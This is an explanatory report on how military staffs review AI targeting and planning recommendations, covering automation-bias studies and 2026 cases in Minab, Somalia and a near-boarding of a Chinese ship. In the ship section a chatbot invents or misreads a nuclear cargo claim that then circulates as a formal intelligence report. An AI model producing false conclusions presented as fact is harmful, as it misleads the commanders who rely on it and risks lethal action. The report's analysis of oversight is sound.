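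Even when DOT&E tests a system, outsiders may not learn the result. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that in August 2026 two members of Congress asked Hegseth to justify the staff cuts and the classification of DOT&E's weapons reports, which had previously been unclassified.

Britain, whose operators took part in DASH-3, instead applies one directive to AI across defence, from office software to weapons. The Ministry of Defence issued the directive, JSP 936 on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers both planning aids and armed drones, with checks that depend on the risk. It requires testing and monitoring throughout a system's life, and each main branch of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for applying it. Like the American policy on responsible AI, it is an internal rule rather than a law, and its broad coverage doesn't prove that the ministry has enough testers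 to enforce it.

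## How staff check a machine's recommendation

A tool that did well in every trial can still give a wrong recommendation on a given day, because the trials did not use that day's data. The staff who receive it therefore make their own checks, roughly in the order below. Rereading the data that the software used can expose a mistake in its reasoning, but only evidence from another source can show that the data is wrong.

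| Check | Who usually makes it | Rereading the machine's data | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date of key facts | intelligence analyst | reading the date in the record | a new image, or a different kind of source |
| Feasibility | planners, tanker and weather staff | recalculating fuel and timing | a call to the squadron, a fresh forecast |
| Doctrinal tests | planning team | judging the plan from its own description | a critique by people who did not write it |
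| Target validation | targeting and intelligence staff | confirming the label in the database | a recent observation of the object |
| Protected sites | targeting staff | searching the stored list | the list owner's latest version, local maps |
| Civilian harm | trained estimators | using the stored building type | recent observation of who is there |
| Legal review | legal adviser | applying the law to the summary | the underlying reports |
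| Decision | commander | reading the recommendation and its score | questions to staff who disagree |

### From the source record to the commander

Suppose software recommends that two aircraft attack a building at 14:00 on Thursday and refuel from one tanker on the way. The database lists the building as a military workshop.

An analyst first checks the facts that the recommendation depends on, such as a building's location and use. Opening the original image can reveal a wrong date in the record, but the analyst needs a new image or a report from another source to learn what happens in the building now. No staff can check every fact in a plan this way, so it makes sense to start with the ones that would change the plan if they were false.

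Planners then check fuel, timing, weather and availability. They can find an arithmetic error or a rule missing from the program by recalculating from the same records. They may learn by phone that one of the aircraft went into maintenance an hour ago. A weather officer can point out that cloud will block a sensor, a problem that some of the software in DASH-2 did not account for.

The doctrinal tests apply to a course of action as a whole. The Sri Lanka Navy's planning doctrine lists them as suitability, feasibility, acceptability, distinguishability and completeness. A suitable plan, which American planners call "adequate", would accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance. A feasible plan is possible with the forces and time available, and an acceptable one is worth its likely cost and risk. A distinguishable plan differs enough from the others to give the commander a real choice,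 and a complete one sets out who does what, when, where and how. Viability, the measure in the DASH trials, is closest to feasibility, so a viable plan can still fail the other four tests. Planners mostly apply these tests by reading the plan, and a fluent explanation may help a weak plan pass.

In target validation, staff check whether the intelligence has identified a building correctly and whether the orders in force allow an attack on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's guide for students of targeting places target development two phases before the commander's decision and three before execution. In the meantime, a workshop may close and families may move in, so staff have to validate the target again shortly before the attack. The aircrew may be the last people able to notice a change.

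Staff also compare the location with the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals and schools. This comparison can catch a mistake only if the site is on the list. If a new clinic is missing, the software will show no conflict, just as it would for an empty field.

In its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) calls for particular care with targets near listed sites. The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph, objecting to its legal reasoning. NATO tied the duty to minimise civilian harm to distinction, the rule that forces may attack only military objectives. The United States derives the duty from proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Legal advisers from two allies may therefore reason differently about the same building.

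Specialists then estimate the harm to civilians. If a workshop is empty at night, an estimate for a night attack would be wrong for an attack at 14:00. A low estimate can also keep a case from reaching senior officials. Under older American doctrine, the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, a target is "sensitive" if the estimated harm exceeds a national threshold for notifying higher authority or if an attack might have bad political effects.

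The legal adviser applies the law and the rules of engagement to these findings, and can catch a misapplied rule or an unjustified estimate. In British doctrine, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser on whether it should. The article gives the example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks, which an attack would probably end. A planning tool is unlikely to have any record of the talks, so a person has to raise the issue.

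The commander then weighs all this and decides. Commanders can notice that an attack no longer serves the campaign's aim, but they usually see only a summary and depend on their staff for the facts.

A series of checks can miss more errors than expected if they all rely on the same data. Suppose a building listed as a workshop is really a clinic, and target validation, the no-strike list, the harm estimate and the legal review each have an independent 50 percent chance of revealing this. The error would survive all four about 6 percent of the time. But if all four rely on the same wrong database entry, nobody has a reason to object, and the error will survive nearly every time. A similar database error appears to have led to the strike on the school in Minab.

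A confidence score doesn't help staff check whether the software has combined reports that belong together. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the American advocacy group ARI, describes a fictional naval officer whose screen shows a hostile boat with 94 percent confidence. She has time to read the score but not to ask whether the radio signal in the data came from the boat in the image. If the software has joined two unrelated reports, the score describes a boat that doesn't exist.

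### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are faulty. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the faulty ones and pass 95 percent of the sound ones. They accept 855 sound recommendations and 20 faulty ones, so 2.3 percent of the 875 they accept are faulty. If they rush and catch only 40 percent of the faulty ones, they accept 60 of them, or 6.6 percent of the 915 accepted.

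To anyone who counts only approvals, the hurried staff looks more productive, because it has approved 40 more recommendations. All 40 are faulty.

The careful reviewers reject 45 sound recommendations along with the 80 faulty ones, so more than a third of their 125 rejections are mistakes. Commanders who keep hearing that reviewers blocked good plans may press them to be less strict, even though the reviewers are doing their job well.

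The table adds three variations. In two of them, a second, equally skilled team reviews every recommendation the first team accepted. In the last, the software makes fewer faulty recommendations, 30 out of 1,000, but the reviewers are hurried.

| Situation | Sound accepted | Faulty accepted | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful team | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| One hurried team | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |
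| Two careful teams, independent evidence | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Two careful teams, shared data that hides 15 of the faults | 812 | 16 | 1.9% |
| Better software, one hurried team | 922 | 18 | 1.9% |

The second team removes 16 of the 20 remaining faults if it has its own evidence. If it reads the same data as the first team, and 15 of the 20 faults are invisible in that data, it removes only four. In either case, it rejects another 43 sound recommendations.

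The last row shows that better software can make up for worse reviewing. People seem to check less when a tool is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Even so, the hurried team with the better software accepts a slightly smaller share of faulty plans than the careful team with the worse software. This comparison assumes that the remaining faults are no harder to spot, which may be optimistic.

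One DASH-2 vendor generated 6,000 options in an hour. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 200 hours, or an eight-hour day for 25 people. Two minutes is enough time to read an option, but not to call a squadron or obtain a new image.

War on the Rocks makes a similar calculation for the war with Iran. At a widely cited rate of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, one person reviewing them one after another without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly 29 minutes per strike, and staff may have checked many of the targets weeks earlier. But anyone who has to approve every strike personally would still have only 86 seconds for each, and adding commanders is much harder than adding analysts.

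### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A planner makes the second mistake if they treat a "no conflict" result from the no-strike software as proof that a site is unprotected.

The largest experiment in a military setting used members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

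People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the peak reflects overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not its limits. These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the drop to 16 percent could reflect better judgment, more stubbornness or both.

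In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a picture guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials with wrong advice roughly doubles these rates, because about half of the advice was correct. Adjusted for practice scores, age and other differences in a statistical model, those rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

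Cadets also paid more attention than the matched civilians to how well developers had tested the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that testing was extensive as when told that it was still under way, while the civilians responded almost the same way in both cases. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made little difference to the cadets. Their attention to testing is encouraging if the claims about testing are accurate. But the same habit could lead an officer to trust a tool too much after hearing that it is "97 percent viable" and nothing about how the trial worked.

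The experiment has several limits. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and the statistical adjustment may not fully remove this difference. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when they had seen much more of modern AI. Their lower error rate may come from training at West Point or from the kind of person who goes there. The design could not measure failures to act when there was no warning.

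The West Point experiment gave cadets only a few seconds to classify aircraft but included no superior officer, so it only partly reproduced the conditions in a headquarters. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticizes tests of AI models for revealing little about how people use them under time pressure and in a hierarchy. It lists the risks of over-reliance, gradual loss of human skill, and anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls later judgments toward it. A captain may also find it harder to reject a recommendation once a general has praised the system.

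### Rejecting sound advice

People can also distrust a machine too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice.

Those percentages look inflated. The paper describes the analysis as covering cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, which comes to about 519 trials with advice. The published total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet already agreed. If so, cadets who kept a correct first answer that the AI agreed with were counted as rejecting correct advice. The true rejection rate is probably much lower, but the published figures are not detailed enough to calculate it.

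Rejecting a machine's advice can be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In two accidents in 2003, by contrast, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to the deaths of three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute those accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

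The Patriot case also shows why training individuals isn't enough. If standing procedures tell crews to rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies, a crew can make the error even when it follows them. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to the organisation rather than to automation bias in the operator.

### Approval and control

American officials usually answer worries about AI by saying that a person has final approval. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI tools could cut processes that had taken hours or even days to seconds.

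David Deptula, a retired Air Force general and the principal attack planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is less clear when a commander doesn't see all the evidence. If software has reduced 6,000 options to three, for example, the commander makes the final decision without seeing most of the choices. War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap".

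Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and the University of Massachusetts Boston. One of them, Joe Chapa, had been the Air Force's director of innovation. MeriTalk reported that in that job he described AI systems as more powerful but less explainable, and argued that trust in them could not rest on technical transparency alone.

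Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, because an officer may approve every strike and still have no time to check the facts. To tell whether this happens, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they reject a recommendation and how many planted errors they catch. The Pentagon does not appear to have published such figures for the Iran campaign, and it may lack the records for some earlier operations. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* says that when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used.

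Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump later ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the policy on such weapons, by early September. Most planning aids fall outside that directive, so tightening or loosening it would not necessarily change how staff review their output.

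Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, doubts that a human decision is always better. In Military Times' "Let the AI do it" (2026), he argued that AI should decide whom to kill once it is better at this than a person and people are confident that it is. He wanted the AI to outperform people even at their best. He also suggested intensive simulation to find out whether operators need to intervene.

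Whoever runs that test would need to weigh the harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 recommendations are faulty. Reviewers with the same skill as before catch eight of them and reject about 50 sound ones, or roughly six for every fault caught. The review does more harm than good if a faulty plan would only waste a flight, but it is worth losing six sound plans to stop one that might kill the patients in a clinic.

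Kendall's main example was a rifleman deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets on an Army range, where the correct answer is known and someone can score thousands of trials. A planning staff often learns the correct answer late, if at all. His argument is therefore much stronger for narrow, repeatable tasks than for choosing between courses of action.

War on the Rocks takes a position between Kendall's and the critics'. It accepts that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also gain the full speed of AI, and it proposes redesigning that oversight. Governments would agree in advance which judgments must remain human. AI would also help with the review, for instance by finding precedents, warning of allies' concerns and acting as a "red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

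An AI red team could read all 6,000 options, which no human team can do. But if it relies on the same database, it will also mistake the clinic for a workshop. AI reviewers have also done badly at noticing omissions in medical notes and answer keys, so staff could not treat a lack of objections as approval. The article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. It also says the process must remain auditable. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. They could not do this if software had chosen the target in a way nobody could trace.

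### Ways to make review work

The easiest way to give staff time to check each option is to show them fewer. Three options for each of 20 problems is 60, and ten people dividing them up could spend 20 minutes on each and finish in two hours. Someone also has to check the filter that removes the rest, or it will determine the most important decisions without anyone noticing. Reviewers could read a random sample of the discarded options to see whether the filter is removing good ones.

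A related idea is to limit what the software does. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command and control programs, favoured narrow uses because people can still judge what the result should look like. An experienced tanker planner can spot an odd refuelling schedule, but nobody has the same intuition about a plan that covers hundreds of aircraft, ships and satellites.

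Requiring reviewers to check sources addresses wrong data more directly. The software could refuse an approval until the reviewer has opened the original report and entered its date. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. But if the program requires a source check for everything, reviewers will soon click through without reading, so it should probably require one only for the few facts that could reverse the decision. Reviewers can also write down their own judgment before seeing the machine's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did, which should reduce anchoring.

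A staff can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. Suppose a staff mixes 50 recommendations with known faults into the real ones, and reviewers catch 30, or 60 percent. If they also caught 48 real faults, the real total was probably about 80, and about 32 got through. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be 14 points higher or lower. The estimate also fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The software must keep every planted recommendation out of actual orders, so exercises are the safest place to start.

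A second team takes more work and is most useful when it has different sources. For example, the staff could give it only the building's location, not the database label, and ask what it thinks the building is. If its answer differs from the label, the staff knows to recheck what the building is. Checking every target this way would be slow, so a commander might reserve it for attacks near civilians or attacks based on a single report.

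These remedies only work if the person who finds a fault can act on it. A right to stop means that an analyst, lawyer or pilot can hold an action until someone answers the objection, and won't be punished for being wrong in good faith. The staff also has to decide what happens if time runs out before a review is finished. A planned attack on a building should wait by default, since the building will usually still be there the next day. But if the review concerns a warning that a missile battery is tracking a friendly aircraft, the staff should by default send the warning at once and correct it later.

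## Wartime errors and what is known of AI's part in them

Armed forces seldom publish accounts of how their checks fail in war, so outsiders mostly depend on journalists and the unnamed officials who talk to them. In 2026, reporters described a strike that destroyed a school in Iran, a false intelligence report that nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship, and civilian harm in Somalia after the US military introduced AI there. Their sources trace a false claim to a machine only in the case of the ship.

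### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described small failures that added up, rather than one catastrophic decision.

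Death tolls differ by source. In early March, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, but Stewart and Ali could not confirm that figure in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Iranian officials later claimed 168 to 180 deaths, including teachers and parents, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Iran's state broadcaster also gives 168, in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The figures probably differ partly because some sources count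 only students and others count everyone killed.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the compound was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school site had its own entrances, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, and archived copies survive. Anyone who looked at a recent image would have had good reason to question whether the site should be labelled as military.

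One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them. But the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies target data and still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. That entry was about nine years out of date by the day of the strike. A date on the entry might have prompted someone to check it, but it would not have led them to the analyst's note.

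In late February 2026, planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on their list. Staff loaded the Minab site and other possible targets into the Maven Smart System, which combines the military's data on one map. The site became a recommended target for the first day. Staffs in past conflicts had taken hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes.

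Nobody who specialised in protecting civilians reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, cutting several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials blamed the missing review on these cuts and on a decision to keep the specialists out of planning. The review was routine but not mandatory. It includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, so it would have been more likely than most checks to find a school, but the officials could not tell whether it would have been enough.

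The timing of the missiles is also unclear. A munitions researcher who examined images for Stewart and Ali thought the missiles had hit the school and the compound at the same time or nearly so. A photograph caption published by Fox News mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the caption is right, someone might have had time to notice the error between the strikes.

### What the investigations have found so far

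Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In early March, two unnamed US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces had probably carried out the strike. That month Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. In July, President Trump told an interviewer that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. As of 21 September 2026, the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released its report.

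A separate intelligence review stalled. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report on the delay. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the Pentagon had for months failed to start the last phase.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". A force has that duty to verify whatever tools it uses, so the finding does not settle whether AI contributed.

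### The dispute over Maven's part

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime", the Arms Control Association reported. Six months later, the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

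Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often form their own ideas of what such tools do, and that these ideas can differ from the contract's terms.

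The two sets of officials do not necessarily contradict each other. If a person skips a check because they wrongly believe the software has done it, the error is human, but it would not have happened without the software.

AI could have contributed in three ways. First, it could have created the false label, but there is no public evidence that it did, and officials trace the label to the old database entry. A map can display a wrong entry without AI, and staff working with spreadsheets from the same database would have seen the same entry.

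AI could also have moved the school up the target list. The site came out of Maven as a recommended target, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether an algorithm ranked it or people ranked it using Maven. Central Command had already given priority to the Guard's navy, so a staff without Maven might also have picked the site.

Finally, people could have checked less because they trusted the software, which is known as automation bias. This explanation is the best supported of the three, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed officials whose institution has an interest in sharing the blame. The company, which has an interest in avoiding blame, has issued a denial. Nobody has published how long reviewers spent on the site or which images they opened. The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault created the pressure to finish quickly, which might have cut the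 checks short even without AI.

Some coverage goes well beyond this evidence. A Czech article republished by BNT, Bulgaria's public broadcaster, states as fact that the machine made a fatal mistake by continuing to treat the school as a military site. It also says 168 children died, while most other sources give 168 as the total death toll. The Arms Control Association's article describes the target list as AI-generated but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Maven's wide use during the campaign doesn't establish that role, because staff also used it for thousands of other targets.

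After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Their addition suggests that Maven lacked such a check in February, or had a weaker one. The new functions might not have saved the school, however. Software that reads only connected databases would still have missed the 2019 note, though comparing old and new satellite images might have revealed the wall and the soccer pitch.

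### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, CNN reported on 18 September 2026 (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The Times of Israel reported that the supposed destination was Iran (*US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged 'nuclear' cargo*).

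The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard form of an intelligence report. The report circulated widely within the military, and commanders treated it as accurate. The reformatting may have mattered as much as the original mistake. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window knows where it came from, but The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the finished report was formatted like any other, so its appearance gave readers no reason to distrust it.

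The military prepared to intercept the ship. Passages from CNN's story, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), specify how many people confirmed each part:

| Claim | CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | four |
| Armed troops were preparing to board | two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | two |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | one |

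Just before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that its author had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation before anyone acted at sea. Townhall (2026) credits a Special Operations Command analyst with catching the mistake, but CNN says a special operations analyst wrote the false report and describes the people who investigated it only as "officials".

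A review of the underlying work stopped the boarding, but only at the last moment. The analyst could have caught the error at the start by comparing the chatbot's answer with the intelligence it was supposed to interpret. The error was harder to catch for those who received the finished report, because they would first have had to find out that a chatbot was involved. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that there is no information on which checks the military applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong.

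A Defense Department official declined to discuss the episode for The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, citing operational security, but said the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's request for comment, and Central Command did not immediately answer The Times of Israel's. According to BNT, a group of Democrats in Congress has called for an investigation.

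Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they relied on CNN and so don't independently confirm it. Some retellings added mistakes. The BNT article says a second analyst formatted the report with a second AI, but The Daily Beast's summary of CNN says the first analyst also did the formatting. Intelligence reports can pick up errors in the same way when they pass between offices.

If CNN's sources are right, AI's role in this case is much clearer than in Minab, because the false claim came from the chatbot. Press accounts call it a hallucination, which implies that the chatbot made up the cargo, but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The manifest may have listed an ordinary industrial part that also has nuclear uses, and the chatbot may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A tool that quotes its sources would help a reader spot an invented shipment, because no document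 would mention it. A wrong conclusion about a real shipment is harder to catch, because the quotation would be genuine and the reader would need to know what the part is for.

CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Without the model's name and version, outsiders cannot test whether a newer model would make the same mistake.

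According to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, and the services have no common rules for catching them. Heavy use makes some errors likely even if they are rare. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, and sent tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million put a serious falsehood into a formal report, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such reports. The public knows about the Chinese ship because someone caught the error and others talked about it. If nobody had caught it, a search of the ship would have found no nuclear components, and officials might have blamed bad intelligence or a last-minute change of cargo without suspecting the chatbot.

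### Civilian harm in Somalia

Each of those cases concerns a single mistake. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to measure AI's effect across a whole campaign. Shabibi carried out the investigation for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, which published it jointly with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. It examines American operations in Somalia, where the US had been carrying out drone strikes and special forces raids against Al Shabaab and other insurgents for over a decade.

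Project Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the program. Engineers first trained Maven's image-recognition models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. The official who led Maven's integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

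The study found that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived. The Intercept headlined its version *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, but in the line below claimed only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This weaker claim is a fair challenge to people who promote AI as a way to protect civilians, because they should be able to show a benefit. The headline suggests that Maven caused the rise, which a before-and-after comparison cannot establish.

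An alternative explanation is that the US carried out more strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes then became more frequent. Dividing the number of people harmed by the number of strikes corrects for their frequency but not for the looser rules, which can also change where strikes happen.

Suppose an average strike in open country harms 0.1 civilians and an average strike in a village harms one. Before the rules change, the military makes 18 strikes in open country and two in villages. Afterwards it makes 30 in open country and 20 in villages.

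| | Total strikes | Civilians harmed | Harmed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| After, if the software has no effect | 50 | 23 | 0.46 |
| After, if the software cuts harm by a fifth | 50 | 18.4 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the software makes every kind of strike safer, but the average harm per strike almost doubles. With other numbers, the software could make strikes more dangerous while that average fell.

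Changes in reporting could also make civilian deaths appear to rise. If local journalists and monitoring groups recorded half of all civilian deaths in the earlier period and 80 percent in the later one, the recorded number would rise by 60 percent even if the real number stayed the same. Better access, more phones or greater interest from foreign researchers could all increase the share of deaths recorded.

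Chance matters too when the numbers are small. If a campaign causes an average of five incidents of civilian harm a year, it will cause nine or more in about 7 percent of years even if nothing about the campaign changes. Deaths vary more than incidents because one strike on a crowded vehicle can account for most of a year's deaths.

A better study would compare Somalia with a similar campaign where the rules changed at the same time but Maven was absent. Iraq and Syria don't qualify because Maven arrived there in the same month. Comparing strikes with and without Maven under similar conditions would be better still, but the number of strikes Maven aided remains classified. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the hardest cases.

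Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's part is known. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, said he was on his way home with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his account of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

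Maven seems to have worked as designed, since there was a vehicle where it detected one, and the detection would count as a success in a test of the software's accuracy. If Barakat's account is true, the error was the commander's judgment that the people inside were a threat. But without the detection, the commander would probably not have known about the vehicle. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book, more than six years after the attack.

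### Records that could settle the question

In the Minab case, the false information was old and stored in a database, while in the ship case a chatbot generated it. In Somalia, nobody outside the military knows which strikes involved the software. Investigators therefore need different records for each case.

| Case | Open question | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Minab | Did staff skip a check because they expected Maven to make it? | The history of the database entry, what each reviewer opened and for how long, and what the screen showed about the entry's age |
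| Chinese ship | Did the chatbot invent the cargo or misinterpret a real document? | The analyst's questions, the documents the chatbot used, its answers and every draft of the report |
| Somalia | Did AI change the harm done by comparable strikes? | For every strike, whether and how AI contributed, the rules in force, the surroundings and the casualties |

The military would need to keep these records automatically and for every operation, because nobody knows in advance which one will go wrong. Otherwise the Pentagon may again be unable to determine what part AI played, as it was with the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

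It would also need to keep the software. Palantir has changed Maven since February, so an investigator who ran the Minab file through today's version would be testing a different system. A saved copy of the program, its settings and the data as they stood that day would allow a fair test. The same problem arises with chatbots, since a vendor may withdraw a model within months.

With such a copy, investigators could examine what would have happened without the software, which no log can show directly. They could give the target file to ten teams with Maven and ten without, disguising it because targeting officers now know about Minab. Suppose seven of the teams without Maven noticed the school and only two of the teams with it did. If Maven made no difference, a gap at least that large in this direction would arise by chance only about 3 or 4 percent of the time, so the result would be fairly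 strong evidence that the software discouraged checking. The teams would also have to work under the time pressure of late February, which is another possible cause of the error.

Records of successful operations matter as much as records of failures, because error rates can't be compared without both. Suppose AI contributed to 90 of the 100 mistaken strikes in a campaign, and to 9,500 of its 10,000 strikes overall. Mistakes then occurred in 0.9 percent of the strikes with AI and 2 percent of those without. As in Somalia, the two groups might still differ in other ways.

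Independent reviewers with security clearances could examine the records and publish counts, such as how many strikes relied on a site record more than two years old, or how many intelligence reports contained conclusions written by a chatbot. Outsiders would then not need to read the secret intelligence. The military could mark chatbot-written conclusions when an analyst first pastes them into a report, which would also warn the officers who read it.

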